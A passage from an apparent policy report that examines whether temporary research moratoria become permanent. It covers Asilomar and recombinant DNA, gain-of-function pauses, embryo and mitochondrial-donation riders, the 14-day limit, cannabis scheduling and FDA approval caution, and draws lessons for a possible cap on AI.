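| Rider on heritable changes to embryos | December 2015 | End of each budget year | None | Rider | Nobody, if Congress does not renew it | Renewed every year |
| 14-day limit on embryo culture | 1990 in UK law | None | None | Criminal law in the UK, law or guidelines elsewhere | Parliament, in the UK | In force; the UK regulator wants 28 days |
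| Cannabis in Schedule I | October 1970 | Completion of studies then under way | April 2026, for some medical products | Federal statute | Justice Department or Congress | Most cannabis still in Schedule I |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, without knowing how the results would behave. According to *Trust in Science*, a paper on the later ban on editing the human germline, they worried most about experiments using bacterial toxins, genes for antibiotic resistance, or DNA from viruses that can cause cancer. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, who was working with a monkey tumour virus, discussed the hazards with about eighty others at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

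In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts that the halt was to last until an international conference could assess the risks. About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that researchers should build containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. This led to four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* considers the meeting's most significant result. Low-risk work could resume with ordinary precautions, riskier work needed special laboratories or weakened bacteria, and a few experiments stayed off limits.

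In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines that its grantees had to follow. It loosened them several times from the late 1970s, as experiments failed to find the feared hazards, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work. Soon after, a company was selling human insulin made by bacteria.

Some scientists had expected safety precautions to hold back research more than they did. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would "increase the time required to reach our ultimate goal", which was to control cancer. Black thought the goal justified some risk, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Precautions did slow research, but the field grew so fast afterwards that the benefits were mostly delayed slightly rather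 than lost.

The guidelines have lasted for half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and ask less of low-risk research. The 1974 halt to experiments lasted seven months in most of the field, but the system of oversight that replaced it is still in place.

### Gain-of-function research, paused three times

In late 2011 news broke that two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread from person to person. On 20 January 2012 the leaders of both teams and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals.

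In January 2012, researchers studying how H5N1 bird flu spreads between mammals paused their work for 60 days. They hoped to explain its benefits to the public and give governments time to review their rules, but the reviews took far longer than two months. The researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, and only for countries that had settled their safety requirements. They told colleagues who depended on US money to wait, and the US health department published its funding criteria the next month. The pause lasted about six times as long as planned, but nobody had to pass a law to end it.

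The US government imposed the second pause. In the summer of 2014, workers at one federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause had no end date and would continue until the government adopted a new policy.

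The US government was slow to set the rules that let it end its pause on funding risky virus research. NIH commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, which an advisory board drew on for its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department took until December to turn it into a review procedure. NIH lifted the pause the same day. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) describes the replacement as an extra layer of review for grants that proposed to make viruses more dangerous. In the meantime, NIH had exempted about half of the 21 projects it first stopped, so the delay held up less research.

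Under the new procedure, the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). People who thought the danger was small found this sensible, but others thought the government had lifted the pause without solving the problem. The suspicion that the Covid-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory strengthened their case after 2020.

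On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt, and two days later NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would refuse new applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June NIH suspended existing projects at least until a new policy was in place, and terminated funding for some foreign ones. The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

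The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced part of a temporary suspension with a ban with no condition for lifting it, although officials must review the policy at least every four years. The ban denies federal money to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. Suspended research that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead once an independent body has confirmed that it falls outside the ban. The ban covers only federal funding, and the policy acknowledges that Congress would have to act to stop all privately funded work.

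For the second kind, the suspension remains until the new system exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that it will be lifted as soon as agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. The policy gives them 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another. The shorter period ended on 17 November, and the longer one runs to mid-January 2027. No notice ending the suspension appears to have been issued by early December. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects are still waiting, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

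Scientists disagree about the policy. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy might prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to the article on Huxiu. Barnett put the 2014 pause among the moratoria that ended quickly, but the controversy looks much less settled over the whole period from 2014 to today.

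### Two riders on embryo research

In 1994 an NIH panel recommended that the government fund some research on human embryos and drafted guidelines for it. Republicans won control of Congress that November. In January 1996 Congress attached a rider, known as the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, to the health department's funding. It forbids the department to pay for creating embryos for research, or for research that destroys them or puts them at more than a small risk. Congress has renewed it every year since, whichever party was in charge.

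The rider restricts only public money, so privately funded laboratories carried on. In 1998 a Wisconsin team used private money to obtain the first human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue. The health department's lawyers then decided that the rider did not cover research on such cells once somebody else had extracted them. A federal appeals court accepted that reading in 2011. Officials can therefore narrow what a restriction stops while its wording stays the same.

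The second rider is much more restrictive. Congress passed it in December 2015, a few months after Chinese researchers reported the first attempt to edit genes in human embryos. Normally, a clinic that wants to test a new treatment applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the FDA must treat any application that involves a heritable genetic change to an embryo as if it had not received it, so the thirty-day period never starts, even if the trial is privately funded.

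This also blocks mitochondrial donation, which is older than gene editing and does not edit any genes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mother. Faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. British doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor, and the change is heritable because a daughter will pass them on to her own children.

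The FDA had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, whether trials would be ethical. In a report published in February 2016, less than two months after the rider, the Academies supported trials under strict conditions, at first only with male embryos, which would not pass on the donor's mitochondria. Because of the rider, the FDA could not use the proposed rules. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft spending bill, but the full committee, which had a Democratic majority, put it back within weeks.

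### What the block on mitochondrial donation has cost

Britain made the opposite decision in the same year, 2015, when Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation after a free vote. The fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, who were all developing normally. In six of the babies, the level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95 percent lower than in the mother's fertilised eggs, and in the other two it was 77 to 88 percent lower.

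The British results allow a rough estimate of what the American rider has prevented. Gráinne Gorman and colleagues calculated in 2015 that women at risk of passing on a mitochondrial disease have about 152 births a year in the UK and 778 in the United States. At that rate, at-risk women in Britain would have had about 1,260 births between the Newcastle licence and the report, and the eight babies are about 0.6 percent of that total. The same share of births to at-risk American women over the same period would be about 40 babies.

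That figure assumes that American clinics would have started as early and reached patients at the same rate. The true number could easily be double or half that. Counting all of the roughly 6,500 American births to at-risk women would overstate the loss, because many of those children are healthy anyway and many women can use a simpler method, in which doctors test embryos and choose one with few faulty mitochondria. Others use donor eggs or adopt. Mitochondrial donation mainly helps women who want a genetically related child but for whom embryo testing would not work.

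The loss affects few people, but for them it is permanent. A woman who was 38 when the rider passed is now too old to benefit from a repeal. The rider also did not stop everyone. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a boy after a related procedure, which his team had completed in Mexico, where no American regulator could supervise it. The long-term health of the British children is still unknown, and the United States has also given up the chance to collect its own evidence.

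### A limit set before anyone could reach it

A US government ethics board suggested in 1979 that researchers should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The embryo loses the ability to split into twins at about that age, when it forms the primitive streak, a band of cells from which the body's layout develops. Some members of Warnock's committee cared about that biological change, while others mainly wanted a number nobody could argue about, so that research could go ahead below it.

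For decades the 14-day limit did not hold back research, because embryos in the laboratory died after about a week. In 2016 two teams, in Cambridge and New York, grew them for twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists have since pressed to change it, because organs begin to form and many birth defects arise from the third to the fifth week, a period that is hard to study in any other way. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. The Health Council of the Netherlands proposed a limit of 28 days in 2023, and the UK's fertility regulator recommended the same to its government in late 2024. But the regulator cannot change the Act, and the 14-day limit is still British law.

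The limit is a weak precedent for entrenchment. Nobody promised to lift it, and people who object to research on more developed embryos have the same reason to object as they did in 1990. Parliament also reopened the law in 2008 and kept the limit. Opponents of a change add that if legislators move a limit as soon as scientists reach it, the public will have little reason to trust the next one. The case suggests that developers may easily accept a cap on AI set above current systems while it doesn't restrict their work, and that the real argument will begin years later, when it does and many people have come to rely on the cap.

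### Cannabis and the studies under way

Of the restrictions in the table that stayed, the placement of cannabis in Schedule I most clearly began as a stopgap. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is meant for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. When Congress was drafting the law, the health official Roger Egeberg recommended putting cannabis there "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". The Act also created a commission to study the drug.

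In March 1972 the commission recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing cannabis for personal use. President Nixon rejected the advice. The law did not tie the drug's status to the commission's findings, so the report left that status unchanged. Campaigners petitioned that year to move cannabis to a less strict schedule. In 1988, after long hearings, a judge at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) recommended the move, but the agency's head overruled him. The case continued until 1994.

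Schedule I also made it harder to produce the evidence that would have justified removing marijuana from it. Officials turned down later petitions largely because nobody had run adequate trials to prove a medical use. Researchers who wanted to run such trials needed a special DEA registration, and for about fifty years they could legally get marijuana from only one farm, at the University of Mississippi. A cap on AI could create the same problem if developers had to prove that advanced systems are safe but could not build any to study.

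The review that finally led to a change began in October 2022 under President Biden. According to the Drug Policy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for looser drug laws, the FDA recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III in August 2023, and the Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024. The proposal received more than 43,000 comments, nearly 70 percent of them in favor of removing cannabis from the schedules altogether. The DEA called a hearing, which stalled, and later cancelled it and started again (DEA, 2026).

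In April 2026, on President Trump's instructions, the Justice Department moved two categories of cannabis to Schedule III: products with FDA approval and those covered by a state medical licence. Opponents challenged the order in a federal appeals court (Ropes & Gray, *Clearing the Haze*, 2026). All other cannabis stays in Schedule I pending a decision from the new hearing, which opened on 29 June. The DEA, which resisted rescheduling for decades, is now defending it. Both sides had filed their final briefs by early November, but the judge had not yet ruled (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

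### What separates the two groups

All three halts that ended gave way to some kind of replacement rule, but several of the restrictions that stayed had a possible replacement too. The NIH panel had drafted guidelines for embryo research before the Dickey-Wicker rider. The National Academies had set conditions for trials of mitochondrial donation, and the 1972 commission had a full alternative policy for cannabis. A replacement rule seems to make it possible to lift a restriction, but someone with the power to adopt the rule must also want to.

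Scientists' power to end a moratorium explains at least part of the difference between the two groups. Their wishes don't, because they wanted to resume work in both. Molecular biologists imposed the 1974 halt and ended it themselves, as flu researchers did with theirs in 2012 and 2013. The officials who controlled the 2014 pause worked for agencies that fund research, and they were under steady pressure from their grantees. Embryologists had to persuade Congress, where few members gain anything by reopening a fight about embryos, and patients with mitochondrial disease are too few to change that.

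Safety objections are also easier to answer than moral ones. A biologist can show that a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory, and a regulator can require a better laboratory, but no experiment can show that destroying an embryo is morally acceptable. A safety objection can still come back if people never agreed on the size of the risk, as happened with gain-of-function research. After 1975, evidence soon accumulated that the danger from recombinant DNA was small. For engineered pathogens, decades without a disaster would prove little, since opponents fear a rare accident that could kill millions. The disagreement about superintelligence is more like the one about engineered pathogens.

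The default had less influence than one might expect. Both riders expire every year unless Congress renews them, yet they have lasted for thirty and eleven years. The 2014 pause would have continued if officials had done nothing, but they ended it after just over three years. One explanation for the riders' survival is that Congress has to pass some kind of spending law, and its staff start from last year's text. Nobody has to defend keeping a rider, so in practice the members who want to drop it have to fight for the change, as opponents of the cannabis restrictions did.

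Eight cases are too few to show how much each of these factors matters, especially as they tend to occur together. For example, the restrictions involving moral objections were also the ones that legislatures controlled. Still, the evidence best fits the explanation that halts ended where the people who could lift them also lost something by keeping them.

### Inertia or settled judgement

Defenders of the embryo restrictions deny that the rules persist through inertia. They argue that a legislature makes a fresh decision each time it renews a rule, even the thirtieth time, and that a limit that survives changes of government is more likely to express a settled moral view than one imposed by a single majority. On this view, the public has knowingly accepted the loss to research. If they are right, critics who call the result "entrenchment" are assuming that the reason for the rule has gone,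 which they still need to prove.

This reply is strong for the 14-day limit, which Parliament adopted after a public inquiry and kept after a full debate. It also has some force for Dickey-Wicker, since Americans still disagree deeply about embryos. It is weaker for the rider on heritable changes. Most members of Congress have never voted on mitochondrial donation separately. They vote on the rider as part of a spending bill hundreds of pages long, and if the bill fails, part of the government can shut down. When Britain's House of Commons voted on the technique on its own, it approved it by 382 votes to 128. Americans might have rejected it, but renewing the rider without a separate vote is poor evidence that they would have.

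The federal restrictions on cannabis are harder to defend in this way. Gallup found that only 12 percent of Americans favoured legalising it in 1969, so the law matched public opinion at first. Support passed half in the 2010s, so whatever moral judgement had kept cannabis in Schedule I in the 1970s was no longer the majority's. Most states now allow medical use, but federal law has hardly changed.

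### Why the list gives no base rate

Half of the restrictions in the table stayed, but the table is a poor guide to how often temporary caps become permanent. Its cases were chosen because people argue about them, and people argue more about restrictions that still bother somebody. Suppose there had been 100 temporary halts, of which 90 ended and 10 stayed. If writers remembered all ten that stayed but only one in nine of those that ended, their lists would contain ten of each, even though only 10 percent of the halts had become permanent.

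Moratoria that were lifted and then forgotten are easy to find. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for three months. It extended the halt once while a panel of residents studied the question, then replaced it with a local safety law in February 1977. Barnett worried that a short pause would be extended. This one was, but it ended within a year, and it seldom appears in arguments about AI.

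Other lists have the same problem. Heninger's list for AI Impacts covers technologies that societies have held back, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He looked for cases where progress had stopped, so the list can show that long pauses are possible but not how common they are. He says that most technologies face no ban or stifling regulation. The opposite bias is also possible. Scientists like to tell the story of Asilomar because it reflects well on them, so a list they draw up may contain too many successes.

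The cases are not independent either. The three gain-of-function pauses belong to one long dispute, and much the same coalition supports both embryo riders. Counting each separately makes the sample look larger than it is. The result also depends on which cases are included and how they are classified. The 14-day limit was never temporary, the 2025 suspension has no outcome yet, and one could count the 1974 halt as either lifted or replaced by permanent oversight.

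To get a usable base rate, researchers would need to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they ended. They could, for example, take every measure that US federal agencies announced as a temporary ban between 1970 and 2000 and record what happened to each within twenty years. They would still have to judge which of those bans resemble a cap on AI, and most would concern things like fishing seasons and airspace.

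## What lasting caution in drug approval has cost

The history of drug approval shows how officials behave when they control the release of something that could help or harm many people. A cap on AI would probably need similar officials to decide when a stronger system is safe enough to use. Congress never intended drug approval to be temporary, so this history can't show whether governments keep a promise to lift a cap.

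### Two ways to be wrong

In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company first tests the compound in laboratories and on animals, then on people. In phase 1, doctors look for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The process commonly takes a decade, most of it before the company applies for approval.

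The application must contain "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that trials have to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The agency must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The FDA can err by approving a useless or harmful drug (a Type I error) or by rejecting or delaying a good one (a Type II error). People injured by a bad drug can be identified, and they or their relatives can sue. People who die while a good drug is under review die of the disease they already had, so nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the libertarian foundation FEE, describes these patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

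Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year but has a one-in-twenty chance of a hidden defect that would kill 2,000 before doctors noticed. Another year of trials would reveal whether it has the defect. Approving the drug now would lead to 100 deaths on average, compared with about 950 from waiting. But an official who approves it takes a one-in-twenty chance of a public scandal, and will almost certainly never have to explain a decision to wait.

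FDA officials have described this pressure. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said he could not find any case where a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings on approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed human insulin made by bacteria, one of the first products of recombinant DNA. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months. Miller recalled that his supervisor accepted the evidence but refused to sign off because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

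Officials can become too cautious even if they care nothing about blame. They learn from injury reports when they have approved a dangerous drug, but they get no such reports about a good drug they held back, because hardly anyone has taken it. Conscientious officials who learn from every mistake they can see will therefore correct for approving dangerous drugs far more than for holding back good ones, and their standards will get stricter over the years.

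The bias weakens when the victims of delay become visible. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and over the next few years the agency created quicker routes to approval. In 2020, with Covid deaths in the news every day, it authorised the first vaccine three weeks after the manufacturer applied. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, concludes that accelerating vaccine approval that year had unprecedented net benefits. In both cases people knew which products they were waiting for, but patients who might benefit from a drug that only a stronger AI could design would have no specific product to demand.

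### The law that followed thalidomide

Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. It never went on sale in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer in charge, kept asking for more safety data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. President Kennedy gave her a medal for keeping the drug off the market.

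Congress responded in October 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also made companies wait for the FDA to approve a drug, however long that took, whereas before they could sell it unless the agency objected. Kelsey had already blocked thalidomide under the old law.

The number of new drugs then fell sharply. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to find out how much of the fall the law had caused. He used data from before 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, then forecast how many would have appeared without the law. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a summary by critics of the agency, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, close to the earlier average of 40, but companies introduced 16.

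Peltzman then valued the missing drugs, based on what buyers had been willing to pay for earlier ones, and subtracted the money the law kept people from wasting on ineffective drugs. He found that the loss greatly exceeded the saving, and that overall the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

Critics of Peltzman's calculation disputed both how many drugs the 1962 law had prevented and how much those drugs mattered. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the forecast and actual numbers of new drugs to the law. But the number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was falling steeply before Congress acted. Thalidomide would also have made companies and doctors more careful whatever the law said, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. FDA officials added that the number of medically important drugs had hardly changed, so most of the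 missing ones were probably minor.

His estimate of the waste was at least as open to doubt. He assumed that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so he relied heavily on which drugs they kept prescribing, supplemented by expert ratings. But when the FDA reviewed products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually found about 1,050 out of 3,443 ineffective, and many of those had sold well for years. The law therefore prevented more waste than Peltzman thought, though he may still have been right that the lost drugs mattered more.

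Economists later used Britain as a comparison, since its companies faced the same shortage of easy discoveries. During the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The difference suggests that American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and that something else caused the rest of the decline. Britain had also introduced safety checks after thalidomide, so the comparison could miss some of regulation's effect in both countries.

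### What British patients could get

The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States more directly by listing the new drugs that reached patients in each country between 1962 and 1971. He found 77 that were available only in Britain and 21 only in the United States. Drugs available in both countries had usually reached Britain first. People began to call the difference the "drug lag".

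Some of the 77 drugs were probably poor or duplicated existing treatments, so the count alone doesn't show that the missing ones mattered. But the gap was widest in some fields where people were dying. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. It approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975, both after long delays.

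Wardell estimated that one British heart drug, the beta-blocker practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage patients' eyes, blinding some, and its maker withdrew the tablets from general use in Britain in 1975. American patients escaped these injuries because the FDA had never approved the drug, but for years they also went without safer beta-blockers that could have prevented many deaths after heart attacks. A regulator quick enough to prevent those deaths would probably have let practolol injure some Americans.

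### Matching the error rate to the disease

Researchers usually design a trial so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. They use the same limit for fatal and mild diseases, although the harm from approving a useless drug or rejecting an effective one differs greatly between them. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would do the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

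The method compares the harm a useless drug does through its side effects with the harm a disease does when an effective drug is rejected. It scores both harms from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). The researchers then choose the trial size and pass mark together to minimize the expected harm to patients. A bigger trial reduces the chance of a wrong decision but delays an effective drug for everyone.

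The result is most extreme for pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in an earlier version of the study, put the severity of the disease at 0.71 and the harm from side effects at 0.07. By these figures, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad for each patient as approving a useless one. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group and gives a useless drug a 27.86 percent chance of passing.

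The table applies these figures to 1,000 hypothetical drugs for pancreatic cancer, each tested in a trial of that size. The harm score is 0.07 times the number of useless drugs approved plus 0.71 times the number of effective drugs rejected.

| Drugs that really work | Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 2.5% | 13 | 96 | 69 |
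| 500 of 1,000 | 27.86% | 139 | 6 | 14 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 2.5% | 23 | 19 | 15 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 27.86% | 251 | 1 | 18 |

The usual standard does almost five times as much harm as the looser one if half the drugs work, as the researchers assumed, but slightly less if only one in ten works. Most experimental drugs for pancreatic cancer have failed, so the pessimistic assumption may be closer to the truth. Even under that assumption, the best rate for trials of this size would be about 8.5 percent, more than three times the usual one.

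By this measure, the FDA is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, because their best rates were above 2.5 percent. The best rate was lower than that for the other five, which include prostate cancer, breast cancer and diabetes. The published version puts the best rate at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. One reason for caution about all these figures is that the researchers used the same value for side effects, 0.07, for every disease, though many cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment.

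The calculation also assumes that companies would test the same drugs whatever the standard. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) examines how they would respond to a looser one. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If a useless drug has more than a 5 percent chance of passing, a company can expect to make money by testing drugs it knows are useless. At 27.86 percent, it would gain about $229 million per attempt on average. The paper therefore recommends setting that chance at about a quarter of the trial's cost divided by the reward, or 1.25 percent in this example. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if developers could keep submitting systems until one passed by luck.

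### A protective rule for women

In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of phase 1 and early phase 2 trials. These women could join once animal studies had examined the effects on reproduction and early trials had shown some sign of benefit. The FDA made an exception for life-threatening diseases. It issued the advice partly because of thalidomide and DES, a hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women for decades and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters.

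The danger was to a fetus, but the rule excluded almost every fertile woman, including those who used contraception, were single or had a husband with a vasectomy. Doctors could already test women for pregnancy before a trial, so from the start the rule excluded many women who could have taken part without endangering a fetus.

The restriction lasted sixteen years, until the FDA dropped it in July 1993 after pressure from women's health campaigners and members of Congress. The agency now accepted that women could weigh the risk for themselves, with pregnancy tests and contraception to protect a fetus. It could act alone because the restriction was guidance, not law.

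Nobody knows exactly how much harm the exclusion did, because nobody ran the missing trials. In 2001 the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, found that eight of the ten drugs withdrawn since 1997 had posed greater risks to women than to men. Four of the eight may have done so because more women took them. In 2013, twenty years after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the FDA halved the recommended dose for women, who clear the drug from their blood more slowly than men. The 1977 guideline isn't to blame for all of this, since women had taken part in many later-stage trials all along. But doctors choose doses based on early trials, and for sixteen years those trials provided little information about younger women.

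### Deadlines that companies paid for

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patient groups both wanted faster reviews, but the FDA lacked the staff to provide them. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies agreed to pay a fee with each application, and the agency committed to deadlines and used the money to hire reviewers. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) describe the two review tracks that resulted. The goal is to review drugs that offer minor improvements in about ten months and major advances in six.

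The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the GAO. The drug lag also reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that the median review from 2001 to 2010 took 322 days at the FDA and 366 at its European counterpart, and that the United States approved about 64 percent of the drugs first.

It is unclear whether faster review made approved drugs less safe. The GAO found that 3.1 percent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law took effect were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to prove much. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a review deadline, and that drugs approved in those months had about five times the odds of later withdrawal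 for safety reasons and about four times the odds of acquiring a severe warning. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the link was not significant in the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and maintained that the pattern held. Withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs could change the result either way.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li later found a similar pattern around informal deadlines. Regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at month-end and before major holidays, and patients report more serious side effects from those drugs. So rushing at the end of a review is probably harmful even where no law sets the date.

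Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the deadlines had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn was 56,000 years. On these figures the law did much more good than harm, though the estimate of the gains rests on assumptions about the value of drugs to patients.

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Congress has done so six times, most recently in 2022, when it extended them to the end of September 2027. It has also used renewals to make corrections. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it caused heart attacks, Congress gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on sale. This sunset clause has been unusually successful, but the companies and the FDA are best placed to prevent the fees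 from expiring, and both have a strong interest in doing so. Companies want their applications reviewed, and the FDA depends on the fees to pay much of its staff.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA long expected two convincing trials before it approved a drug, although the law has allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997 (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*). On 18 February 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would now be the default. They argued that a single trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and that a second adds little if both have the same flaws (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

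Statistically, the change is large. A useless drug with a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial has only a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. The two-trial standard is stricter than Isakov and her co-authors recommended for any disease on their list, so their work gives some support to the new default. But their model covers only the risk that a useless drug passes by chance. A second trial run by different doctors on different patients can also expose mistakes in the first, and a looser pass mark would not replace that check.

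Critics objected as much to how the policy was made as to the policy itself. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, complained that a two-page opinion piece did not explain who had been consulted or what evidence supported the decision. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the approach reasonable and said that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial, but he wanted far more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the FDA's drug centre, said the policy and its announcement were among his reasons for leaving. Public Citizen, a consumer group, noted that Makary and Prasad predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence.

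A nonbinding draft guidance in June supplied some of the detail. A company could combine one sound trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or an exceptionally persuasive trial with weaker evidence from early studies. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA issues revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as widening the circumstances in which one trial is enough. AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter on antibiotics, describes it as clarifying the old principle without changing it.

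Makary had also promised much faster reviews for favoured drugs, and in June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher programme meant to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of which came at least eight months sooner than usual. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS. Others suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands for lower prices. DeGette (2026), the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee, complained in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that the programme had no predefined criteria.

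What followed should discourage both sides of the argument about caution. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department denies this. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some policies that Makary's team had announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. By December the White House had named another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner during Trump's term.

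The FDA has also lost many of its reviewers. DeGette puts the job cuts of early 2025 at 3,500, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency still had more than a thousand vacancies in November. The 1992 reform put both its deadlines and money for reviewers into law. The voucher programme set much tighter targets when the agency was short of staff, and it depended on one commissioner who could leave.

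### A permanent gate

Drug approval fails the first of the four checks, because Congress meant it to be permanent. The 1977 guideline had no end date either.

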